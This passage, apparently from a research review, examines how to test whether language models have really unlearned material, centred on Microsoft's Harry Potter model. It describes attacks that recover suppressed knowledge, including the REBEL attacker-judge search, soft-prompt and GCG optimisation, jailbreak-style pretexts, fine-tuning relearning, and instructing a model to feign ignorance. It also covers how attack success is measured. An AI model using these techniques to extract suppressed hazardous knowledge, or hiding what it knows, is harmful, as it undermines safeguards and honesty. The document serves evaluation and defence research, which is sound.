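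They also compared the likelihood of true and false answers to questions about the series. Unlearning made the true answers less likely, but they remained clearly more likely than the false ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the two groups gave a p-value of about 10⁻²³ before unlearning and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ after it. If both tests used the same number of answers, the gap that the test measures shrank by only about a quarter, since p is roughly 2e^(−cD²), where D is the gap and c is a constant. As with TOFU's truth ratio, badly chosen false answers may account for some of the remaining gap.

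For the third sign, the paper reports 57 percent for the original model and 50 percent for the unlearned one, but it describes this figure in two ways. The main text calls it the share of correct responses under attacks designed to force an affirmative answer, with no information about the true one. The chart's caption calls it the share of Harry Potter texts that are compressible, which would mean that the search used each text as its target. The first version would be stronger evidence, because a search without access to the answer can't put it into the prompt.

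On either reading, the unlearned model kept most of what the test could detect in the original. The paper gives no error bars, so the drop of seven percentage points may be due to chance. The printed example is Dumbledore's remark that our choices reveal more about us than our abilities do. People often quote this line outside the novels, so the model may have learned it elsewhere.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimised the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the model instead of the tokens themselves. This raised the Harry Potter model's score on 55 questions about the series from 3.6 to as much as 30.9 percent, close to the original model's 34.5 percent. Łucki and colleagues used a modified GCG on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU, and raised its accuracy from 29.9 to 53.9 percent. Its accuracy before unlearning was 64.4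 percent.

### REBEL, an automated search for leaks

GCG needs the model's weights, and its prompts rarely look like anything a person would type. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that needs only the model's replies and produces readable prompts. It uses two additional language models, an attacker and a judge. The attacker rewrites a question, for instance as a hypothetical scenario or a role-play. The judge compares the unlearned model's reply with the answer that model should have forgotten, scores the reply from 0 to 1, and decides whether it is a leak.

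The best-scoring prompts go back to the attacker with their scores. If a prompt scored low, the attacker has to abandon that approach. If it scored in the middle, the attacker keeps the main idea and rephrases it, and if it scored high, the attacker only polishes the wording. The first round produces 1,500 versions of the question and keeps the best 20. The second produces 80 versions of each of these and keeps 12, and three smaller rounds follow. The search tries at most 1,500 + 20 × 80 + 12 × 50 + 8 × 40 + 5 × 40 = 4,220 prompts per question and stops at the first leak.

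Rybak and colleagues ran REBEL on 400 TOFU questions about invented authors and 100 multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP. For comparison, they also recorded a single answer to the plain question and drew up to 1,000 answers without refining the prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one success for the five unlearning methods tried on both benchmarks. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and the two methods whose names begin with "Idk" train the model to say it doesn't know.

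| Method | TOFU, one answer | TOFU, 1,000 answers | TOFU, REBEL | WMDP, one answer | WMDP, 1,000 answers | WMDP, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| IdkDPO | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 | 32 | 66 | 93 |

A single answer does not reliably predict what the search will find. On TOFU, IdkDPO leaked nothing when asked once but leaked on 22 percent of the questions under REBEL. When the models answered once, SimNPO seemed to forget slightly better than NPO on both TOFU and WMDP. Under REBEL, it did much worse than NPO on TOFU and much better on WMDP. Rybak and colleagues conclude that resistance to adversarial prompts is a separate property, which the usual scores for forgetting do not predict.

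An expert reviewed a set of the judge's verdicts and found no false alarms among replies that scored 0.95 or higher. The judge treated borderline replies, with scores around 0.8, as clean. But it was wrong in one reported case. The correct answer to a TOFU question was that no public information exists about whether an author is working on a new book. An unlearned model invented a title for the next book, and the judge called this a leak.

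The experiment didn't run the same search on a model that never learned the material, though TOFU's reference model could have served as this control. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 60 percent for SimNPO is recovered knowledge.

### Where the comparison fails

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually assumes that the model has the information it refuses to give, and tests only whether it will comply. Schwinn and colleagues note that researchers generally count an attack as successful if the model responds to the request, without checking that the response is correct. That standard would be useless for the Harry Potter model, which readily answers when asked who Harry Potter is but gets it wrong. An attack that made it say more might only produce more false answers.

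If nobody can extract a fact from an unlearned model, the fact may be gone or the suppression may be unusually robust, and prompts alone can't distinguish the two. Failed jailbreaks don't have this ambiguity, because the harmful knowledge is still in the chatbot's weights and the refusals have held.

An answer also counts as a leak only if the model could not have guessed it. A model that never trained on TOFU's author profiles could have given any of the answers that Rybak and colleagues print as successes. In one example, the model had to say which genre an invented author specialises in, and the answer was Star Wars. The successful prompt asked which universe the author's work belonged to, and Star Wars is one of the first fictional universes anyone would name. In another, the model placed the novels of an author called Rajeev Majumdar in a South Asian setting, which the name suggests.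 A third prompt mentioned an author's identity and the challenges in his community, and the model described him as LGBTQ+.

Guessing is a bigger problem in multiple-choice tests. On WMDP, REBEL succeeds as soon as one of its prompts makes the correct letter the most probable of four. If a model knows nothing but some changes of wording shift its choice to a random letter, ten independent shifts have a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of hitting the correct letter at least once. REBEL's result for IdkNLL was 93 percent. Doshi and Stickland measured 71 percent accuracy on hazardous biology for a Llama 3 model before any unlearning. Rybak and colleagues also used a Llama 3 model, though on a sample of 100 questions. Since their result was so much higher, their search probably found correct answers that the original model would not have given to the plain questions.

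Rewording can also change what the question means. One printed WMDP prompt turned a question about whether a procedure is possible into one about whether it always works. The most probable option changed, and this counted as a success, but it is hard to tell whether the model had recovered a fact or sensibly answered a different question.

The prompt may also contain the answer. REBEL gives its attacker the correct answer, though on TOFU it tells the attacker not to reveal it. In one printed example, the question was where an invented author grew up and how this might have influenced her writing. The correct answer was that she grew up in Karachi, and that its diverse landscape shaped her understanding of geology. Both of the attacker's prompts named Karachi and mentioned geology. The model replied with a description of beaches, mountains and deserts, which the judge scored at 0.95. The model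 had already named Karachi in its reply to the plain question, which was a real leak, but the judge scored that reply at only 0.20. In the multiple-choice version, the attacker may be advised to add keywords unique to the correct answer.

An optimised string can contain an answer in a less visible form, as Feng and colleagues argue. The compression ratio test guards against this by requiring the prompt to be shorter than the text, but a ratio just above 1 gives weak protection. At 15 bits per token, a 6-token prompt can hold 90 bits, while a good language model might need only about 72 bits (3 per token) to specify a 24-token sentence of ordinary prose. With these figures, the ratio alone would rule out a hidden answer only if it were above 5.

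GCG seems unable to use this capacity, since it never compressed the random strings or the unseen news. Schwarzschild and colleagues also consider a stricter threshold, under which a text counts as memorised only if its ratio exceeds what an ordinary compression program achieves on it. Far fewer texts meet this threshold, but those that do are better evidence than REBEL's successes, because a model would not reproduce a long sentence word for word by luck.

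Another safeguard is to develop the attack on some questions and test it on others. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of vectors on a quarter of their Harry Potter questions, with the sole aim of making the model begin its replies with affirmative openings that did not contain the answers. With these vectors, the model correctly answered up to 28.6 percent of the remaining questions. The vectors could not have contained those answers, because the optimisation never used them, but they might have made the model more inclined to guess.

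### Why success rates are hard to compare

A single verified leak, however it was produced, refutes a claim that a model has completely forgotten something. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, often serves as this kind of "existence proof" and need not measure anything. Problems begin when researchers rank attacks or models by the share of attacks that succeed.

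A jailbreak's success rate is usually the share of goals it achieves, such as questions answered, and each goal may allow one attempt or hundreds. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreak study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89 percent for its new method and 31 percent for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. The new method drew 392 replies to each request under various sampling settings and kept the one that looked most successful, while GCG drew only one. A request with a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The two figures therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show that the new method is better.

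To test the effect of repetition alone, they also gave another Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge.

Research on unlearning has the same problem. REBEL could try 4,220 prompts per question, while the comparison method, plain sampling, stopped at 1,000 answers. On TOFU, the rate for SimNPO under plain sampling rose from 41.25 percent after 500 answers to 45.25 percent after 1,000, so more samples would have narrowed the gap to REBEL's 60 percent, though perhaps only slightly. REBEL also used the correct answer and the judge's scores as guidance.

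Schwinn and colleagues argue that sensitive information should stay hidden over many attempts, so for the Harry Potter model they count a question as answered if any reply contains the right keyword. By this rule, 100 ordinary samples per question, with no attack on the vectors, answered 27.8 percent of the questions. The best vector attack reached 30.9 percent, only about two more of the 55 questions. Combining the two reached 38.2 percent, above the original model's 34.5 percent. But the original model gave only one answer per question, so the unlearned model's higher score presumably comes from the extra attempts rather than from more knowledge.

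These figures cannot be compared with the 50 percent that Schwarzschild and colleagues report, or with the familiarity score of 0.007, because the tests behind them used different questions or texts, definitions of success and kinds of access to the model. A fair comparison would hold all of these fixed and plot the success rate against the number of replies for the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model never trained on the material to be forgotten.

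Errors by the judge can distort a comparison even when everything else is equal. If a share α of replies are real leaks, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of real leaks that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of clean replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. This could easily happen with unlearning methods, since some produce models that refuse politely and others produce models that write gibberish.

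A longer search produces more false alarms. Under REBEL, GradDiff leaked on 8.25 percent of the TOFU questions. If the judge's errors were independent, wrongly flagging one reply in 50,000 would be enough to produce this rate even if the model never leaked. The search also favours prompts that the judge scores highly, so it tends to find the judge's mistakes along with the model's leaks. An expert review of a sample of verdicts is unlikely to detect such a rare error. Checking every successful attack would detect it, which for GradDiff means reading 33 replies and the prompts that produced them.

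## Releasing the model for outsiders to challenge

Other researchers could run these searches on the Harry Potter model only because Eldan and Russinovich had published its weights. The release was their third test. In the web post announcing the model on 4 October 2023, they asked readers to "try to recover the erased knowledge and share your findings".

MediaPost's *How Harry Potter At Hogwarts Helped Microsoft AI Researchers Prove A Point* quotes Eldan inviting people on X to break the model "by making it spit out Harry Potter content". It also repeats Russinovich's comment to Bloomberg about the choice of subject, that almost anyone could think of suitable prompts, including people who had never read the books. This makes it easy to find testers, but most of them will ask about the famous characters and events, which encyclopedias also cover. They will mostly find leaks that Eldan and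 Russinovich can describe as encyclopedia-level knowledge.

### What Microsoft claimed

Eldan and Russinovich write in their abstract that they "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". The model card, a description published with the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is more cautious. It describes the model as having lost "(almost) all knowledge" of the series and warns that users will probably find "a few minor leaks".

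A single clear leak contradicts the abstract, unless "effectively" allows for exceptions. The model card allows for a few minor leaks, but it gives no maximum number and no rule for telling a minor leak from a major one. Eldan and Russinovich counted about two explicit leaks when they graded 300 completions, while Lynch and colleagues' later grading came to the equivalent of 27. Someone could defend the card's wording after either result.

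### Ten queries on a home computer

Adam Shostack, who wrote a 2014 book on security design, was one of the people who accepted the invitation. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) describes running the model on a 2019 iMac with Ollama, a program for using language models on a personal computer, with all settings at their defaults. The table summarises the ten queries in his main experiment and the labels he gave the answers.

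| Query | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A story about a boy who lived under the stairs | Timmy finds a hidden tunnel and plays in it | none |
| The boy who survived an attack by an evil wizard | no output | none |
| The same query again | Jack, aged 10, is attacked on a camping trip | none |
| What is a mudblood? | a creature with the power of light and dark magic | none |
| What is a muggle? | ask a friend who likes "the harry harris series by jasper fforde" | implicit |
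| What is a muggle? | a non-magical person in the Harry Potter series "by Terry Pratchett" | explicit |
| What do you know about "he who shall not be named"? | Voldemar Grunther, from the video game series *The Elder Scrolls* | implicit |
| Tell me about "he who shall not be named" | eight works, starting with the Harry Potter series "by Michael Scott" | explicit |
| What is a mudblood? | a low-level player in the game *Final Fantasy XIV* | none |
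| Define "mudblood", with the most popular use of the slur | a person of supposedly impure ancestry | none |

The sixth answer is the best evidence, because the query contained nothing from the series except the word "muggle", and the model supplied both the correct meaning and the name of the series. The eighth answer is weaker evidence than its label suggests. It links the phrase to Harry Potter, but it describes the villain as a powerful and shadowy figure who seeks power over the world, and it repeats that description, with at most one word changed, for four of the other seven works.

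The two muggle queries differed only by a final full stop, yet one answer named Harry Potter and the other a "harry harris" series. The model was evidently sampling its answers, so a tester who asked only once might have concluded that it had forgotten the word.

Shostack excluded the last query from his statistics because the words "slur" and "blood" might have been enough to produce the answer. He still reports two explicit and two implicit mentions in ten queries, but excluding the last query leaves nine, one of which produced no output. The exact rate doesn't matter much, because even with two successes in ten, a 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of explicit mentions runs from about 3 to 56 percent.

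He found the clearest leak later, and it is not in the count. A colleague suggested asking about a news article in which a British man named Harry Potter complained that his name made his life ridiculous. The model generated an explanation that he shared the name with Harry "The Boy Who Lived" Potter from J.K. Rowling's series. The query mentioned neither Rowling nor the nickname. This answer alone contradicts the abstract, although it again contains only information that an encyclopedia would include.

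The implicit mentions are harder to judge. "Voldemar" is two letter changes away from "Voldemort", and Shostack found no trace of a Voldemar Grunther on the web. But Llama 2 often invents things, and in their web post Eldan and Russinovich attribute the model's made-up answers to this habit, which it had before the unlearning. On the model card, it answers "Who is Harry Potter?" by describing a 25-year-old Australian with diabetes, whereas in the paper it describes a British actor. A model that invents answers like these will sometimes produce a name close to one in the books by accident.

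When Shostack asked for a story about "the boy who lived", the model first added "in the cupboard" and, on a second attempt, "in the wall". Harry Potter lives in a cupboard at the start of the novels. Shostack thought the series had clearly influenced both replies, but he acknowledged that he had no criteria for "influenced" and left them out of the count.

He also had no comparison model. If the original Llama 2 had told a similar story about Timmy, the first query could not have revealed any forgetting. A model that had never trained on the novels would have shown how often names like Voldemar appear by chance. The lack of comparisons matters little for the explicit mentions, since the model named the series without help, but it makes the implicit ones almost worthless as evidence.

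In *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, a Shostack + Friends Blog post about the experiment, Shostack explains that he had seen only the informal write-up, not the full paper, before he experimented. He considers this an advantage. If he had read about the dictionary of some 1,500 distinctive terms, he would have assumed it included "muggle" and probably would not have tried the word. Knowing how a defence works can lead a tester to skip the attacks it was built to stop, even if it doesn't stop them. But that knowledge can also suggest attacks a newcomer would miss.

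The forum post *Who is Harry Potter?* is an example of this second approach. Its author had read how the method works and published two predictions before looking at any evidence. The first was that the model would fail on text very unlike the novels. For instance, if it were given the code of a Harry Potter video game that breaks off after "Hermione", it would add "Granger". The second was that the model would still reproduce the plot in generic words. Someone could give it the opening of an obvious imitation, with invented names for the school and its headmaster, and count the school's houses in each continuation. If four came up much more often than three or five, the continuations would reveal a fact about Hogwarts without using any distinctive names.

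The second prediction is worth testing because the familiarity score would miss such a leak. The test would need a reference model that was never trained on the books, since four may be a common number of houses in other school stories too. Nobody in the comments under the post reported trying either idea.

### Eight tests by Lynch and colleagues

Lynch and colleagues made the most systematic use of the release, and Eldan sent them his evaluation prompts. They first surveyed 17 earlier studies of unlearning and found that none had tested an unlearned model in other languages or with jailbreak prompts, and only one had tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. They then ran eight tests on the Harry Potter model.

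Four of the tests tried to raise the unlearned model's familiarity score, which Lynch and colleagues had measured at 0.09 without any attack. In the first, GPT-4 translated the completion prompts into Spanish and Russian. Both the original and the unlearned model scored much lower than in English, and the unlearned model still scored lower than the original. Lynch and colleagues read this as a sign that the forgetting carries over to other languages, but they add that Llama 2 was too weak in these languages for a firm conclusion. Schwarzschild and colleagues did get Rowling's name by asking direct questions in Russian, so the translated completion prompts evidently missed some of the knowledge that remained. Doshi and Stickland tested models unlearned by other methods and found that translation and worked examples were the most effective of their changes to the questions.

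The second test put one of two jailbreak-style instructions before each prompt: a statement that the model knew everything about Harry Potter, or a request for help on behalf of someone who was beginning to forget the details of the books their grandmother used to read aloud. Familiarity rose modestly, both in absolute terms and relative to the original model.

For the third test, the researchers gave the model context, either the first few lines of the first novel or a GPT-4 summary of the series in one or three paragraphs. This also raised the model's score, bringing it closer to the original model's. The researchers tried to keep the answers to the completion prompts out of the summaries, but even the short one names Ron, Hermione, Hogwarts and Voldemort, which are natural completions for many of the prompts. If the grader was given only the original prompt, it would have counted a "Hogwarts"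 copied from the summary as an explicit leak.

In the fourth test, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on five-sentence excerpts from the first three novels, totaling either 800 or 8,000 sentences (about 1 or 10 percent of the whole series). They used a single graphics processor and low-rank adaptation, a low-compute method that trains a small set of additional weights. After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model's familiarity score was close to the original model's score before any extra training, but still below the original's score after the same training.

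That result is weaker evidence against forgetting than it seems, because the excerpts contain the most common names. A model that had never seen the books could also learn from 8,000 sentences that Harry's friends are Ron and Hermione. Measuring how much of the gain came from recovered knowledge would require training a model that had never seen the books on the same excerpts.

In all four tests, the unlearned model scored lower than the original. This supports Eldan and Russinovich, since the effect of their fine-tuning survived changes of language, hostile instructions, added context and retraining. But Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score favoured the method, because both concern the books' vocabulary.

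For the fifth test they therefore switched to trivia. GPT-4 expanded a sample of questions into a set of 1,239. In one version, the tested model wrote a short answer, which GPT-4 graded. In another, the tested model chose between a true and a false answer. The false answer was either easy to rule out or a plausible alternative from the Harry Potter world. With two choices, the gap between the original and unlearned models was much smaller than on familiarity. With short answers, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original.

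The short-answer result is hard to reconcile with Schwinn and colleagues' finding that, without an attack, the unlearned model did far worse than the original on their 55 questions about the series. Schwinn and colleagues checked answers for keywords, whereas Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade them, so GPT-4 may have marked vague or wrong answers from both models as correct. The two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty or wording. Having people grade a sample of the 1,239 answers would help to settle this.

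The sixth test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Lynch and colleagues trained one for each layer of each model to tell from the activations at the last token which of two trivia answers was correct. On the easy questions, the probes were equally accurate for both models and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On the hard ones, the unlearned model's probes were somewhat less accurate than the original's. A second kind of probe, which makes almost no use of the correct labels, gave similar results on the easy questions and erratic results on the hard ones.

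A probe trained on labelled answers might partly learn what a plausible answer looks like, so here too it would help to have a reference model that was never trained on the forgotten data. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. It estimates how much information the original and unlearned models share about the forgotten data, and finds a significant amount even where the standard scores look good.

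The seventh test compared unlearning with instructing the model to feign ignorance. One version told the model to answer questions about Harry Potter incorrectly, and another asked it to hide its knowledge from copyright lawyers. The instructions lowered the original model's familiarity, but not to the unlearned model's level, and they hardly affected the unlearned model.

The last test measured damage to related subjects, using 45 to 50 prompts each on English mythology, the production of the Harry Potter films, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. Familiarity fell in four of the five and did not change in the fifth. With so few prompts, a single explicit reference changes a score by about 0.02, so only the larger losses mean much. Lynch and colleagues single out mythology and film production. Whether the loss on film production counts as damage depends on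 what the model was meant to forget. If the aim was to imitate a model that had not read the novels, it should still know who made the films. But the model card claims that almost all knowledge of the series is gone, including what came from other sources, and by that standard some loss on film production is closer to a success.

### Why a two-choice question gets around the method

The fine-tuning left the original names in the text of the novels and changed only the labels. This makes the model less likely to write "Ravenclaw", but does not directly train it to misunderstand the word in its input.

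A two-choice question puts both candidate names in the prompt and asks for "A" or "B", so the model never has to write a name. These letters are not specific to Harry Potter, so the training labels did not teach the model to avoid them. If the model still associates Hedwig with Harry's owl internally, this association can make it more likely to choose the right letter. Lynch and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the gap between the models shrank.

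It can't be the whole explanation, because the short-answer questions required the model to write names, and the gap disappeared there as well. The researchers also point out that the fine-tuning changed how the model continues stories, which is a different task from answering trivia questions. Two-choice questions are also easier, because a model may recognise a right answer it could not have recalled, or reject an obviously false one without knowing anything about the series. If the original model does little better than guessing on the hard questions, the gap will be small whatever the unlearning did.

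### Rules for a public challenge

Most of the disputes over these results come from not specifying things in advance, starting with the claim itself. Shostack was able to refute the abstract's claim with a few queries. If Microsoft had claimed that the model would do no better than a model never trained on the novels on questions answerable only from the books, that claim would have been much harder to refute with a single answer about muggles, but a systematic test could have checked it.

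A challenge also needs comparison models, which organisers can use to check the test before anyone uses it. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show what can go wrong without this check. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 texts, then started again from the same base model and fine-tuned it on only 800 of them, so the second model had never been fine-tuned on the other 200. They then applied a membership test to the deleted texts and comparison texts. A score of 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish the two groups, and a score near 0 or 1 means it separates them almost perfectly.

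With one collection of books and one model, the retrained model scored 0.257, so the test would have rejected a model that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted texts. The comparison seems to be at fault, because the base model had probably seen the books containing the deleted texts in pretraining, but probably not the books containing the comparison texts. When the researchers instead compared the deleted texts with unused texts from the same pool, the score rose to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem, and for only one pairing of data and model, so it does not show that the change works in general. It does show why organisers should first run a test on a model that was never fine-tuned on the deleted texts, and discard the test if that model fails.

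Organisers must also decide what counts as a success before the results come in. Gulati and Wunder fixed three conditions before their main experiments:

- The membership score must be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The model's average loss (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) must move at least half as far on the deleted texts as retraining would move it, and at most a fifth as far on the retained ones.
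- Perplexity, another measure of prediction error, may rise by no more than 10 percent on retained and unrelated texts.

They judge each training run separately, because an average could hide a failed run. None of the settings they tried for three unlearning methods met all the conditions. If they had relied on the membership score alone, they would have accepted some badly damaged models.

The rule for a challenge like the Harry Potter one has to cover near misses. One workable version would count an answer as a leak only if it contains a correct fact from the series that the prompt did not supply and a reference model rarely gives the same answer. Shostack's "muggle" definition would probably count, and "Voldemar Grunther" would not. Whether the cupboard answer counts would depend on how often the reference model gives it.

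Someone also has to check the submissions, and a judge that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a share α of answers really leak, and TPR and FPR are again the judge's rates of correct and false alarms, the share of flagged answers that are real is

TPR × α / (TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α))

Gulati and Wunder use this formula for tests that try to identify deleted records, assuming one deleted record for every 100 others. At that rate, if a judge flagged 90 percent of leaks and 5 percent of clean answers, only about 15 percent of the answers it flagged would be leaks.

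Participants should record their failed attempts. Shostack printed the answers that revealed nothing along with those that did, so readers can calculate the share of answers that revealed something. Nobody can calculate this for the release as a whole. The Hugging Face page at one point counted 720 downloads in the previous month, but most people who tried a few prompts and found nothing presumably never reported it. Published reports therefore make a model look leakier than a typical user would find it. Without a log of attempts, a lack of reports is equally uninformative, because the model might have resisted thousands of attempts or few people might have tried.

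Fixed limits make the results comparable, since more attempts bring more leaks. The rules should state how many prompts and samples each participant may use and, if the weights are available, how much further training they may do. Participants who exceed these limits can still report what they find, but separately.

### Weights or prompt access

Publishing the weights of the model trained to forget Harry Potter created almost no risk, because anyone could already download the original Llama 2 and buy the novels. The decision is harder for a model that is supposed to have forgotten how to make a pathogen. If the unlearning only suppressed that knowledge, anyone who can undo the suppression can recover it from the published weights, and the developer can't take the weights back. A participant who publishes a successful attack would help more people do this.

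Prompt access is safer because the developer can log queries, limit them and close the interface. Testers can still do more than ask questions. The Harry Potter model is also in Microsoft's Azure catalogue, where users can send it prompts, choose the sampling settings and request the log probabilities of tokens, which are enough to repeat most of the probability tests. However, the catalogue's sample request sets the temperature to 0.2, so a tester who copied it would almost never see a rare leak.

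Testers who can only prompt a model cannot probe its activations or fine-tune it. If none of them recovers the forgotten knowledge, the result supports a claim about the interface but is weak evidence about what the weights contain. Organisers could partly address this by running participants' attacks themselves and returning only the scores. They could also make a model forget an invented subject instead of the dangerous one and release its weights freely, though a method that works on invented facts may fail on real ones.

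Outsiders need the original model for comparison, but when personal data is deleted, anyone who has both models may learn whose it was by checking which texts became less likely. Gulati and Wunder therefore reserve access to both models for an authorised auditor, such as a regulator.

### Later challenges and collections of models

Most later public challenges invite people to build unlearning methods instead of attacking a finished model. The SemEval competition is the largest language-model example discussed here. It received more than 100 submissions from over 30 institutions, according to Ramakrishna and colleagues. Its organisers released models with 7 billion and 1 billion weights, along with sample documents to forget and to keep. The competition had a known target, fixed scoring and private test data, all of which the Harry Potter release lacked. But participants were not asked to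 break one another's models, so the results cannot show how well the winning methods would resist a determined attacker.

U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge*, a 2025 competition on models that generate images from text, comes closer. Participants had to remove a concept from a model, and the edited model was also supposed to withstand prompts designed to bring the concept back. The series continues with ECCV's *The 3rd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing (U&ME)*, scheduled for 9 September 2026.

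*MUSE* (2024) is a public benchmark that researchers can use to test unlearning on texts that include the Harry Potter books. It tests eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights and scores six properties, including whether a model can handle a series of deletion requests. Many of the methods damaged the models' general ability and worked poorly when deletion requests were repeated or large.

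A good public challenge could use a collection of models like the one in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned 103 models on material in one or more languages, trained a matching version of each without the part to be forgotten, and made 287 unlearned models from the fine-tuned ones. With this many matched versions, a tester could check whether an attack recovers more from an unlearned model than from one that never learned the material, and whether this holds across methods and languages.

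### Evidence of deletion for an outsider

Even a flawless challenge would give a person who asked for deletion only indirect evidence. If outsiders find no leak, the data may be gone, or the attacks may have been too weak. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) object that the usual evaluations of unlearning ignore whether a developer can offer the user any evidence of deletion. Retraining does not supply such evidence by itself. Liu's remark that the algorithm is the proof holds for the developer who ran it, but everyone else has to take the developer's word that the data was left out. Even a record of the training is not conclusive. Tiwary and colleagues cite research in which such records could be forged by reordering the data.

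They propose that developers produce evidence with a statistic that compares the original and unlearned models. For a question x and an answer y, it is the average drop in log probability over the answer's tokens:

G(x, y) = (1/|A|) × Σₜ [log p_original(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log p_unlearned(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

|A| is the number of tokens in the answer. If the original model gives each token a probability of 0.6 and the unlearned model gives it 0.001, the gap is log 600, or about 6.4. The developer calculates G for the deleted data and for retained data. Auditability is then the chance that a random deleted example has a larger gap than a random retained one, so a value of 1 means complete separation.

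Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap to tell deleted data from retained data. For these methods, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage called GapWiden, which raises the gap on deleted data to at least 6 and keeps it near zero on retained data. On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, GapWiden raised the auditability of a model unlearned by gradient ascent from 0.623 to 1.000.

But a larger gap also makes the model behave more oddly when someone asks about the deleted data, which can reveal the deletion. The second stage, GapVeil, is meant to hide this. The original model drafts each reply, and the software calculates the gap for the draft. If the gap is above a threshold, the software rejects the draft and has the original model write another that avoids the rejected draft's content words. After both stages, average auditability across eleven unlearning methods was 0.997 on the same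 TOFU task, and the score for retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, auditability rose from 0.812 to 0.994, while retained knowledge fell from 0.420 to 0.400.

These figures are weaker evidence of deletion than they appear. GapWiden trains the model directly on the statistic that the audit measures, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. The user also has to trust the developer's calculation of the statistic, because it uses two models that the user never sees. An independent auditor with access to both models could check the calculation. But a large gap shows only that the unlearned model assigns the deleted text a low probability, and a model that merely suppresses the text would do the same.

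A more basic objection to GapVeil is that every reply comes from the original model, while the unlearned one only detects replies that should be blocked. The deployed system therefore still contains everything the user asked the developer to delete. In this it resembles the filter that Thaker and colleagues placed in front of a model that knew all the TOFU authors. Tiwary and colleagues also warn against using their method on open-weight models, where anyone with the weights might exploit the widened gap to extract the deleted data. GapVeil could not have been used for a release like that of the Harry Potter model.

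## Telling removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

Two models can give identical replies to every prompt even though only one of them contains knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. Suppose the first was never trained on the books, and the second is the original Llama 2 with a filter that detects every question about them and substitutes the reply the first model would give. If the filter never makes a mistake, no prompt can distinguish the two models.

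Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by the weights instead of the replies. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Imagine that the true year, and therefore the training data, had been 1949 instead. If unlearning removes the fact completely, it should produce the same weights in both cases, apart from the chance variation between any two training runs. In symbols,

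I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. A model that consistently avoids the year 1948 does not meet this definition, because anyone who notices the avoidance can infer the answer.

Calculating this quantity would require retraining many models with altered facts, so testers with access to the weights look for surviving knowledge indirectly. They train the model a little further to see whether the knowledge returns, or they examine the model's activations.

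### How a relearning test works

Unlearning may leave the facts in place and only teach the model to avoid the subject. In that case, training on a few of the facts could undo the avoidance and bring back others that were not in the new training text. A relearning test checks whether this happens.

The tester divides the targeted facts into two groups, so that knowing one group does not help anyone work out the other. If the training text mentions Ron's sister Ginny Weasley, for example, asking for Ron's surname is no longer a fair test. The tester then briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on the first group and asks it about the second. It helps to try several learning rates, which set how far each step changes the weights, and to ask the questions at several points during training, because too little training may not undo the avoidance and too much may overwrite any knowledge that remains.

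Next, the tester gives the same training and the same questions to a reference model that was never trained on the removed material. Its answers may improve too, as Phi-1.5's did when Feng and colleagues trained it on questions about invented authors. Running the original model through the same procedure shows the most the test could recover.

The table gives invented results for two relearning tests, each with 200 withheld four-choice questions.

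| Invented example | Correct before training | Correct after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, unlearned model | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Test A, never-trained reference | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
| Test B, unlearned model | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Test B, never-trained reference | 28% | 53% | 25 points |

The unlearned model gains 25 points in both tests. In test A, the reference model gains only 3, so the training text contained little that helped answer the withheld questions, and most of the unlearned model's gain must come from knowledge already in its weights. In test B, the reference model gains just as much without ever having had the knowledge, so the gain is ordinary learning. The unlearned model still scores 2 points higher, but with 200 questions each score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

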